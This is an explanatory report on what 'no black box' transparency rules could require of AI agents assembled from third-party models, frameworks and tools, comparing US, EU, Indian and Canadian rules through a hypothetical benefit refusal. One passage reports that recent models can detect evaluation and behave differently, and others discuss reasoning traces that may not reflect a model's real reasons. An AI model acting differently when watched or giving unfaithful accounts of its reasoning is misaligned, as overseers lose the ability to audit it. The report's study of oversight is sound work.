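# What "no black-box" transparency rules could mean for AI agents built from third-party models and frameworks

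## How an agent is built from other companies' parts, and what can be hidden in it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a database, sending a message, paying an invoice or refusing an application. In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they can't. Buyers, regulators and firms increasingly say that an agent must not be a black box, but they mean different things by this. Some want to read the agent's instructions or a record of its actions. Others want the model's written reasoning, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output), or an explanation of the computation those weights carry out.

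The supply chain complicates all of these demands because one company seldom makes a whole agent. A model provider trains the model or serves it to others. An integrator builds the agent by connecting the model to tools and a framework, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results to the model. A deployer, often a different organisation, uses the agent on real cases and is responsible for the outcomes.

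How common is this? Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use, and collected survey answers on 86 more such systems. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, whose weights the provider keeps to itself. Prompting an off-the-shelf model, without touching its weights, was the approach in 70% of cases. Third-party frameworks were less universal: 60.7% of the surveyed agents ran on one, but only three of the 20 in the interviews did, so a good many firms write that layer themselves. (The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks, in 2025, and they warn against treating the shares as fixed estimates.)

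### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI whose framework is open source. A turn starts when a request arrives. The framework then assembles the model's input, a long list of items: the system prompt (standing instructions), a description of every tool the model may call, notes on the working environment, and finally the request. Many agents also add memory from earlier sessions and any documents found by a search. In Codex, each item has a role that determines how much weight its content should have. System messages rank highest, followed in order by the developer's messages, the user's, and the model's own earlier messages.

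The framework sends this list to the model provider's server, which arranges it into a prompt and runs the model. If the model writes a final message, the turn ends. It may instead write a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", often after a stretch of working text known as a reasoning trace. The model cannot run the command itself, so the framework runs it, appends the call and its result to the list, and sends the whole list back. The model then starts again from the longer list. An agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times in a single turn.

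Codex resends the history each time it calls the model, so whoever runs the framework handles nearly everything that goes into and comes out of the model. Storing this data creates an action log, which is a record of the inputs, model calls, tool calls and results of one run.

The integrator can see nearly everything, but Bolin also describes some limits, even with framework code that anyone can download. OpenAI's server puts a system message at the start of the prompt and controls its content. The server returns the reasoning trace as a short summary plus an encrypted block, which the framework must send back on the next call and which only the server can decrypt. Outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item,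 which stands in for the earlier conversation. An integrator who kept the full history still has it, but can no longer read all of the model's input.

### A refused housing-benefit claim

In a hypothetical case, a city uses an agent to decide housing-benefit claims. An integrator built the agent from a closed model accessed over the internet, an open-source framework, and another vendor's income-checking tool. A claimant submits payslips showing about £1,750 a month, below her household's £1,900 limit. The framework combines the system prompt, the benefit rules, the tool descriptions and her claim into the model's input. The model calls the income tool, which returns £2,050, and then calls a second tool to record a refusal. Her letter states only that the claim does not meet the conditions for an award.

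At least four things could have produced that letter. The system prompt might tell the agent to refuse when in doubt, and a mismatch between the payslips and the tool would count as doubt. The £2,050 might come from a job she left in the spring. The model might have responded to her address because it learned in training to associate that part of the city with fraud or unpaid rent. Or the provider might have updated the model a week earlier, and the old version would have passed the file to a caseworker.

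These can also combine. If the old figure created the doubt and the prompt line turned it into a refusal, correcting either one would have got her the money.

| Possible cause | Evidence that bears on it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse when in doubt" in the system prompt | The prompt text in force that day | The integrator; the city, if its contract provides for a copy |
| Outdated income figure | The figure the tool returned | Whoever keeps the action log, the integrator or the city |
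| | Where the figure came from, and its date | The tool vendor |
| The model's response to the address | The claim as the model received it | Whoever keeps the action log |
| | The weights | The model provider |
| | The computation on that claim | Usually no one, since providers do not routinely store it |
| Model update the week before | The model name the agent requested | The integrator |
| | Which version answered, and what had changed | The model provider |

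The framework's maintainers are missing from the right-hand column. They publish the code, but the integrator runs a copy of it on its own machines, so the maintainers ordinarily have no record of the claim. They can tell the claimant less about her case than the makers of any other component can, even though the framework is the most open part of the agent.

Model updates are an ordinary hazard for agents. Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose prompts and tests were so closely fitted to one model's behavior that a newer model broke the agent, and some teams keep old models running alongside new ones for that reason. A model's name may not identify which model answered. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that routes requests to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". An integrator that logs only the alias needs the provider to confirm which model handled the request.

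According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's abuse-monitoring logs may contain customers' prompts and responses, and by default it keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or some other need requires longer. If the city's model came from a provider with similar terms and the claimant appealed after six weeks, the provider's copy of her case might well be gone. Any remaining copy would be one the integrator or the city had chosen to make.

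### Secret, unrecorded, specialist, or not understood

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives the standard account of why algorithms are opaque and separates three forms of opacity. First, a company or state may deliberately keep its methods secret. Second, code may be public but incomprehensible to most people, because reading it is a specialist skill. Third, a machine-learning model may be opaque even to specialists, because it optimises over very many variables at once, which does not match the way people reason about meaning. The paper is about classifiers such as spam filters, which take one input and give one output.

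An agent can be a black box in a fourth way if nobody recorded what happened. Missing records matter less for a classifier, since anyone who has the model and the input can usually run it again. An agent's refusal depends on what an outside tool returned at that moment, on documents that may have changed since, and on text that the model generates partly by chance. If no one stored these, full access to the code and weights won't recover them.

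Secrecy is the form of opacity that disclosure can fix. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives COMPAS as a clear example, a statistical model that American courts consult when they sentence offenders. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify how it worked because the developer claimed trade secrecy, but anyone with statistical training could have assessed the method if given access. The benefit agent's system prompt is opaque in the same way, as is any message that the model provider inserts ahead of it.

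Cofone and Strandburg (2026) write in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that firms usually defend such secrecy by claiming that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people game the system. They argue that both claims can protect a decision-maker's own interests and shouldn't be accepted at face value, and they explicitly extend the argument to AI agents. They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that wins someone an outcome they don't deserve, which excludes using knowledge of a system to avoid an unjustified refusal. By that definition, a claimant who learns of the "refuse when in doubt" line and sends in a letter from her former employer has not gamed the system, so the city would need some other reason to keep the line from her.

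They also think people overstate technical opacity, since a firm can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model, such as what data it learned from and how its errors are distributed across groups. That seems right, within limits. A table of wrongful refusals by neighbourhood would strongly suggest that addresses matter, but this claimant couldn't learn from it whether her address affected her case.

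An action log can be openly available and still be unintelligible to nearly everyone who opens it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe that traces are often too long and complex to inspect, especially for people without technical training, and they build software that condenses a trace into a step-by-step report. This is Burrell's specialist form of opacity, and the remedy is to translate the log into terms readers can follow, because disclosing more of the same material would only give them more to get through.

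The remaining hidden part is the model's computation, which no one understands. If the address tipped the decision, it did so through a computation over billions of numbers, and the provider's own engineers may be unable to find where. Rost describes a harder problem, which is that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and behave differently. An inspector may therefore see behavior that the public will not, and full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. He argues more broadly that as systems outgrow their overseers, opacity shifts from secrets that disclosure can fix to forms that it can't. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is too thin so far to support much more. It consists of one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, in which the most capable systems also happen to have the weakest institutions around them.

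### Four senses of "why did it act?"

Even if nothing were hidden, the claimant's question of why the agent refused her would be ambiguous. She might be asking what the agent was told, what steps it took, what caused the refusal, or what would justify it. EU law calls for explanations of automated decisions but doesn't define "explanation", so it doesn't settle which of these is meant.

The assembled input shows what the agent was told, including the prompt line, the benefit rules, her payslips and the figure of £2,050. It doesn't show which of these affected the output. A model can fail to follow an instruction, and it can respond to a detail, such as an address, that no instruction mentions.

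The action log shows that the agent read the claim, called the income tool, got a number and recorded a refusal. The method of Vineis and colleagues shows how much a good account of the steps can leave out. For each requirement of a task, it reconstructs whether the agent behaved as though the requirement was settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that settles it. This catches an agent that acts without evidence. In the benefit case, though, the income check would probably pass, because the agent treated the income as known and the tool had returned a figure. The trace does not show that the figure was months old. Vineis and colleagues state that their method does not judge whether the final answer is right, and that the mismatches it finds do not by themselves establish a fault in the tools.

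Saying that the prompt line caused the refusal means, roughly, that the agent would have done something else without that line. A transcript records only what the agent did, so someone has to find out what it would have done otherwise, for instance by running the agent again with the line removed.

None of this shows whether the refusal was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that explain an action from reasons that favour it, using Othello as an example. He kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it, because she was faithful. Similarly, if the income figure was out of date, the tool's answer explains the refusal, but the benefit rules never supported it, given the claimant's true income. Conversely, if the claimant really did earn £2,050 but the model would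 have refused anybody from her street, the rules would support the refusal, but no city would want to defend its cause at a hearing.

The encyclopedia entry also describes motivating reasons, which are the considerations that the person acting takes to favour the act. Othello's motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself, not the fact that he believes in it. An agent's reasoning trace reads much like a list of motivating reasons ("reported income exceeds the limit, therefore refuse"), but it may not report the factors that determined the output. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does, and testing for this requires experiments.

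Lawyers and computer scientists have drawn the line between explanation and justification for automated decisions in particular. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, say that an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person who receives it. They work through a lender's model that scores applicants for risk of default. A common technique called SHAP splits one applicant's score into contributions from each fact about him:

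0.4 (the model's average score) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The applicant's score is over the lender's threshold, so the lender turns him down. He knows precisely what raised his score, but he has been given no reason why two recent defaults should count for more than a steady job. A more precise explanation of the score would not give him one. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also treats justifiability as a separate goal, amid criticism that explanations produced after the fact are often rationalisations.

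This last sense may be the one that matters to the benefit claimant, because she wants the right decision. If the city could show what her income really was and which rule applied to it, it would have answered her without opening the model. The auditor who must decide whether the next thousand refusals are safe also needs to know how the model reached its decision, because bad reasoning that gave the right result in her case is likely to give the wrong one for somebody else.

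### What builders mean by transparency

People who build agents professionally don't converge on one of these questions either. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of one large, unnamed technology company. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager or designer. Each had built at least a prototype of a system in which several language-model agents work together, and had used it in daily work. Each interview was scheduled for an hour. Three researchers then spent seven weeks sorting the transcripts into themes, using 89 codes.

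The answers varied. One participant wanted open models, open code and a package that would let outsiders reproduce the results. Two wanted users to be told plainly what a system cannot do. Another thought it was too early to bother users with transparency and wanted it for debugging, so that developers could see the inner workings. Participants also asked for a visual display, either a group chat if the agents converse or a flow diagram if they pass work along, and for high-level summaries that would build users' trust. Those concerned with compliance asked for the data sources and processing steps behind an answer. One asked for measures of bias in the output. Another said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them" and described transparency as something developers want after a surprise, when they need an audit log to reconstruct which information an agent fetched and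 why it picked a given tool.

Naik and colleagues sum up the builders' framings as reproducibility, boundaries, debugging, visual display, trust, compliance, tracing after the event and evaluation by metrics. None of the framings they report is mainly about explaining the computation inside the model, which is what many researchers would take "black box" to refer to. The builders mostly wanted to see what was happening between the parts of the system.

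The "catch-22" comes from the participant labelled P06, who said that businesses need transparency to trust agents with their operations over the long run, but that prospective customers first want proof that an agent works and ask about transparency only afterwards. By then the organisation has begun to rely on a system whose builders had little reason to make it transparent. Most kinds of opacity can still be fixed at that stage, though at greater expense, because a firm can publish a prompt or write a summary later. It can't recover records that were never kept. If the city asks for action logs only after the first appeal comes in, there will be no log of the refusal being appealed.

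A sample of thirteen people is enough to show that several meanings of transparency coexist inside a single company, but not how common each one is or whether a hospital or a small software firm would produce the same list. Naik and colleagues acknowledge the narrow sample, and add that they collected perceptions and did not measure how transparent anyone's system was. They also left out senior executives, who might have had more to say about what customers ask for before signing. The participants count as users because they used their own tools, but they could open the code when something went wrong, whereas the benefit claimant has only a letter.

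## What current rules actually require

"No black box" is a slogan with no single legal meaning, and most of the relevant rules don't use the phrase. These rules require a particular firm to keep or hand over something, and a firm can fully meet one of these duties but not another.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) defined "black box" in a February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors. The circular calls a trading algorithm a "black box" if its users don't know its logic and can't replicate it, and a "white box" if the logic is open to them and they can replicate it. SEBI allows providers to offer black boxes without showing investors the logic, but they must register as research analysts, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

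That definition suits a program with fixed trading rules better than it suits an agent. Even if an integrator published its system prompt, code and list of tools, the agent might decide the same claim differently on two days, because chance and new data from its tools both affect the result. Users would know everything the integrator knows but still couldn't replicate the result. SEBI's wording leaves it unclear whether such an agent would be a black box.

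### The US government's purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services, so a clause it adds can reach a great many vendors. In 2026 it wrote one for AI. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained an unusually specific duty for agents. Any system that used "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes" had to summarise the steps between input and output, and the summary had to be available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, in the user interface. At a minimum it had to cover:

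- the system's intermediate actions and "decision points"
- model-routing decisions (which of several models handled a request), with a rationale
- the retrieval methods used, with links to every source and the relevant excerpts.

If a federal agency ran the housing-benefit agent under this draft, the summary would show that the agent looked up the claimant's income, got £2,050 and recorded a refusal. If the income tool counted as retrieval, the excerpt might also show the date of the record, and a caseworker could then spot that the job had ended in the spring. That would improve on the letter she received. The summary would not show whether her address affected the refusal.

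The draft also did not specify whether the framework or the model should write the summary. A summary the framework compiles from the action log will report the steps reliably but won't explain why the model chose them. If the model writes the summary, it may give reasons, but they may not reflect how it actually chose the steps. The phrase "decision points" fits either version, and the draft set no accuracy test for the summary.

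The March text would also have given agencies rawer evidence. GSA defined the government's data to include logs and any system prompts submitted by or created for the government, and gave the government full ownership of both. Contractors had to supply tools for keeping detailed records of all processing of that data and for exporting the data in a machine-readable format. An agency could therefore have claimed ownership of the line "refuse when in doubt" if the integrator had written it for that agency. Ownership would be harder to claim for a prompt that the integrator used for all its customers, and seems harder still to claim for a message that the model provider inserts ahead of the prompt.

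On request, contractors would have had to document the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", but only with documentation that already existed. When a contract ended, they would have had to delete the government's data unless told otherwise in writing, so an agency that hadn't exported its logs by then would normally have lost the vendor's copy.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. As Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain, it covered only language models, where the March draft had covered AI systems generally, and it exempted contractors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with a separate set of duties for each. (The Business Software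 Alliance (2026) objected that most of the duties concerned measures that only the model's developer controls.)

The revision seems to have kept the duty on intermediate steps. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the model still had to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output and make that record auditable, including for agentic processes. This is a law firm's paraphrase, and the exact wording matters because "steps" are things the framework can observe, such as a tool call, while "reasoning" suggests the model's own account of why it made the call.

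Paraphrases of this draft may be unreliable, since at least one of two firms describing it has misread the text. Pullin and colleagues write that GSA dropped a March provision that barred systems from refusing requests based on a vendor's own policies, but Letson and colleagues list the same provision among those GSA kept.

The June draft's privacy and tracing requirements were also in tension. Letson and colleagues report that it called for audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data". Such a log could record that the agent called the income tool, but not the £2,050 the tool returned or the payslips that contradicted it. A vendor could probably meet both requirements by keeping a log without content for its own staff and giving the agency a full one. If it kept only the log without content, the auditable record would be close to useless for explaining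 a refusal.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the final version in the autumn as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists "agentic system" among the products the clause covers, provided that the language model is a material feature and handles government data.

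It is unconfirmed whether the duty to summarise intermediate steps remains. Will describes the changes to scope, bias, liability and subcontracting but doesn't mention this duty, and GSA told contractors not to expect a line-by-line comparison with the earlier text. The omission may be mild evidence that the duty stayed, since a reporter listing changes would have had reason to mention the removal of something so specific. But that inference is too weak for vendors to price a contract on or for agencies to assume they will get an audit trail.

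Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final clause still requires contractors to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the government's "unbiased AI principles". Wiley adds that they must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability wherever compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. That requirement could well cover a system prompt, although it is not a general right to read one. Wiley also reports that the definition of the government's data now excludes "third-party proprietary data". The figure an income tool returned would presumably still belong to the agency, but the vendor's underlying record, including its date, might not.

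The final clause also covers model updates, giving contractors seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance or truthfulness. This would help with the fourth possible cause of the refusal, the update a week earlier, but only if somebody recognised the change as a degradation. An update that moved borderline claims from "send to a caseworker" to "refuse" might have improved the model's average score on every test the vendor ran. The March draft was better suited to catching this. It required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the agency run a successor model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 if it was minor. The agency could have put the same claims through both models and compared the answers.

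### What the White House budget office makes vendors disclose

The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-26-04, on how to apply the order to purchases. The memo requires vendors to make at least four disclosures for any language model an agency buys: an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, and its known limits); resources that help users; and a channel for users to report bad outputs.

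Agencies that need more can ask about training, evaluation results, the controls available to the customer, and modifications by anyone other than the original developer. Asking about modifications is useful when the seller is an integrator or reseller, because the developer's model card describes the model before anyone else changed it. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding model weights. Under the executive order, disclosing the system prompt is one way a vendor can show that it has been open about any ideological judgments in its product.

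All of this describes a product in general. A careful card might include a warning that the model performs worse on some kinds of address, which an agency should want to know before it signs, but no card can show what happened to a particular claim. The memo requires less information about individual cases than GSA's March draft did, even though the draft borrowed from the same policy and cited system cards as an example of suitable documentation.

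### The EU's AI Act

Most of the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits. If the city in the example were in the EU, its agent would almost certainly count as high-risk. Under the Act, the "provider" is the firm that builds the system, which here is the integrator, not the company that trained the model.

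Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 require the integrator and the city to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the logs should still exist if a claimant appeals after six weeks. But the Act mostly leaves the contents of the log to the integrator. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and otherwise requires logging of events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. A log that recorded a call to the income tool at 14:02, without the result, would help an engineer watching for outages but would not help the claimant. It is arguable whether such a log would be lawful for a benefits agent.

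Article 13 requires "instructions for use", a manual that the integrator writes for the city. This manual is separate from the system prompt, which the Article does not require the integrator to hand over. It must cover the system's accuracy and limits, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Where applicable, it must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A good manual would state clearly that the agent refuses doubtful claims, which a less informative manual might describe only as "conservative handling of discrepancies".

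Suppliers also have to pass information down the supply chain. Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the provider of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation covering the model's capabilities and limitations, acceptable uses, input and output formats, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Many open-source models are exempt. Article 25 requires other suppliers to agree in writing to give the integrator the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would apply to the income-tool vendor but not to the maintainers of a free, open-source framework, whose exemption does the claimant little harm.

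Unlike these provisions, Article 86 gives the claimant herself a right. A person whom a high-risk decision seriously affects can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The city would have to say that an agent handled the claim, that it relied on an income figure of £2,050 from an outside source, and that the figure was over her limit. It would not have to explain the model's computation, and it might not have to mention her address if nobody at the city knew that the address had mattered. The Article puts the duty on the deployer alone, although the deployer may understand the system less well than anyone upstream.

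Most of this is not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, part of the "digital omnibus" package, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duty on general-purpose model providers has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

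Article 86 is in a chapter of the Act that took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the provisions that define those systems. The natural reading is that claimants can't use Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could conceivably disagree.

### The Court of Justice on explaining a decision

In the meantime, the claimant has a stronger position under an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much that phrase required. The EU Court of Justice clarified it on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

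The case began when a mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process would be enough.

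This rules out sending the claimant the agent's full action log, which would list every step in a form she couldn't use. It also rules out sending her the model's weights, if the city could obtain them, because they would be even less useful to her. The Court suggested instead telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the benefit claimant, the city would say whether an income of £1,750 would have led to an award.

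The ruling is harder for a city using an agent to meet than for a credit agency with a fixed scoring formula, which can change one input and recalculate. The city would need the original inputs and the same model version, and would have to rerun the claim with the changed figure, probably several times because the output varies. The GDPR does not prescribe an action log for this, but a deployer without one will struggle to produce the answer the Court described. The ruling also concerns what the firm "actually" did, so a plausible explanation written afterwards should not satisfy it.

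The Court also found an Austrian law on trade secrets incompatible with the GDPR. The law in effect let a firm refuse access, as a general rule, when an answer would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims secrecy must instead give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The city's integrator could still argue that its prompt is confidential, but it could no longer decide that claim itself.

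The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and many deployers of agents keep a member of staff in the process. The Court had already limited this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply to the city if a caseworker approves whatever the agent recommends, but it probably doesn't if she reopens the file and checks the payslips.

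### A bank supervisor's approach

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which aims to keep banks solvent and well run, published the final version of its guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

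OSFI expects an institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, and match the amount of documentation, independent review and monitoring to the rating. Complexity and autonomy can raise the rating, so an agent that approves loans should face more scrutiny than a spreadsheet that forecasts branch traffic. The assessment also considers how well people can explain a model's output, in proportion to the risk. OSFI does not set one level of explainability for every model or prohibit models that fall below some threshold.

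A bank that buys a model from a vendor is still responsible for it and has to manage its risk as it would for a model it built, even when it can't see inside. In practice, that may mean testing the model more thoroughly, limiting what it can decide, or not using it. The guideline doesn't give customers a right to an explanation, so a borrower who is refused a loan would have to look for that right in other Canadian law. But the guideline could give the bank's reviewers leverage to demand evidence from the vendor before the agent handles any applications, when the vendor is most likely to provide it.

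The table compares these rules. "Unconfirmed" marks a duty from the GSA drafts that may or may not be in the final clause.

| Rule | Instructions (system prompt) | Logs | Reasoning | Weights | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBI circular, 2025 | Not to users | Each order carries an identifier | No | No | Research report, kept by the provider |
| GSA clause, March 2026 draft | Government owns prompts created for it | Yes | Summary of intermediate steps | No | Existing documents on decision logic, on request |
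| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | Restricts partisan content | Yes, auditable | Summary, according to Pullin and colleagues | Expressly exempt | No right for the affected person |
| GSA clause, effective 19 October 2026 | Documentation where compliance depends on configuration | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Neither draft required them | Documentation and testing methods, on request |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The underlying order accepts it as one form of disclosure | No | No | Agencies should avoid asking | General documents about the model |
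| EU AI Act, high-risk uses, from December 2027 | A manual for the deployer, not the prompt | Yes, for at least six months | No | Not to deployers or the public | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Only as far as the explanation needs it | Not as such | No | No | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| OSFI E-23, from May 2027 | As part of model documentation | Monitoring, in proportion to risk | No | No | To the institution and its supervisor, in proportion to risk |

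## First view: the agent's instructions must be open to inspection

Few of these rules would let an outsider read all of an agent's instructions, although that may be the simplest thing a "no black box" rule could require. People write the instructions, and other people can read them without any training in computing. A caseworker who reads "refuse when in doubt" can see what is wrong with it, and the integrator can delete it the same day. Nobody can read and correct a model's weights in this way. No technical obstacle prevents a firm from showing its instructions, so a firm that hides them has chosen to do so.

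*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system prompts and similar standing instructions. Some of those papers praise the instructions because a developer can change how a system behaves by editing a sentence, without retraining the model.

This view applies even if the model doesn't follow every instruction, because the instructions are still evidence of what the firm wanted. Similarly, if an employer gave its recruiters a written order to reject older applicants, the order would be objectionable even if the recruiters ignored it, and the applicants would have good reason to want to see it.

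### Who writes what the model reads

A rule that covered only the system prompt would miss a lot of the text that steers an agent. Suppose the benefit agent's first call to the model contained these lines, all invented:

| Line in the model's input | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Today is 3 November 2026. Follow the provider's safety rules. | The model provider |
| You decide housing-benefit claims. Refuse when in doubt. | The integrator |
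| Tool "income_check": returns a person's verified, up-to-date income. | The income-tool vendor |
| Do not stop until you have recorded a decision. | The framework's maintainers |
| Memory: caseworkers upheld the last nine refusals. | The model, in an earlier session |
| Retrieved passage: the monthly limit for this household is £1,900. | The city |
| Claim form with address, and payslips showing £1,750 a month. | The claimant |

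The integrator wrote one of the seven lines, and on its own that line sounds merely cautious. Someone who read only the system prompt would miss the vendor's description, which gives the model a reason to trust the tool over the payslips, and the framework's line, which gives it a reason not to leave the claim for a caseworker.

Real agents contain text of all these kinds. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which agents chose a tool more often after researchers made its description longer or more favourable. Frameworks also add their own instructions. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a feature that keeps Codex working until it judges a goal complete or exhausts its budget. The feature seems to consist mainly of two stored prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn.

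The model provider's own instructions are the hardest to see. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The model answered correctly, although he hadn't supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instructions had been added to the hidden ones without replacing them. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployers can also add prompts without seeing anyone else's, and that in some supply chains no single party is well placed to know the complete set.

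### Why the template isn't enough

A firm can publish only a template in advance, meaning text with blanks that software fills in and optional lines that it includes or leaves out for each call. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publishes its prompts in a templating language called Jinja. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a page on a Chinese developer site, reproduces one of them. Its lines about web search or memory appear only if that feature is switched on. A reader of the template can't tell which lines a particular user's call contained, or what other software added afterwards.

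The assembled input also grows with each call. In the benefit case, the £2,050 appears only after the model has used the income tool, so anyone who wants to see what information the model had when it refused the claim needs the input to the call that produced the refusal.

Developers came to want inspectable instructions for practical reasons. By early 2024, many were using frameworks that rewrote their prompts, and some struggled to find out what those frameworks sent to the model. In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) recorded each request with a proxy, a program that sits between the framework and the model provider. One framework turned a one-line question about what pet to get into two model calls, with a page of formatting instructions attached. Another made seven calls to produce a plan for reading more books. An experimental feature of LangChain, a widely used framework,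 made four calls to solve a puzzle about water jugs, and one of its built-in prompts contained the typo "Let'w", which made Husain doubt that anyone had tested it.

He wanted the final text to decide whether he needed the framework at all. A regulator's purpose is different, but the same recording would serve it. However, the recording misses whatever the provider adds afterwards.

### Published prompts in practice

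Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, which an integrator's software would use to reach the model. A city that read the published text would learn about Anthropic's chat app but very little about its own benefit agent. Willison reported in 2025 that Anthropic had deliberately published none of the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent.

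xAI started publishing after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, one of them a question about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had got round the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised stricter checks, and said it would publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every alteration.

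This is a strong case for open instructions. One added instruction is a very plausible cause of a sudden fixation that shows up under every topic, and a public record of changes might have exposed it within minutes. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI didn't disclose who made the change or how. Grok gave its own version of the instruction, but models can invent such things. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that the company never clarified whether the same change caused a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

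Publication then failed its first serious test, because an auditor reading xAI's published prompts would not have seen the instructions Grok was using. On 7 July 2025, an update to other code in the system fed Grok a set of old instructions. They affected how it read users' posts for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, and its output included antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives xAI's account of the fault. xAI's prompts were already on GitHub, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that their published history did not include a line the company blamed, which called Grok "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI was updating the repository by hand.

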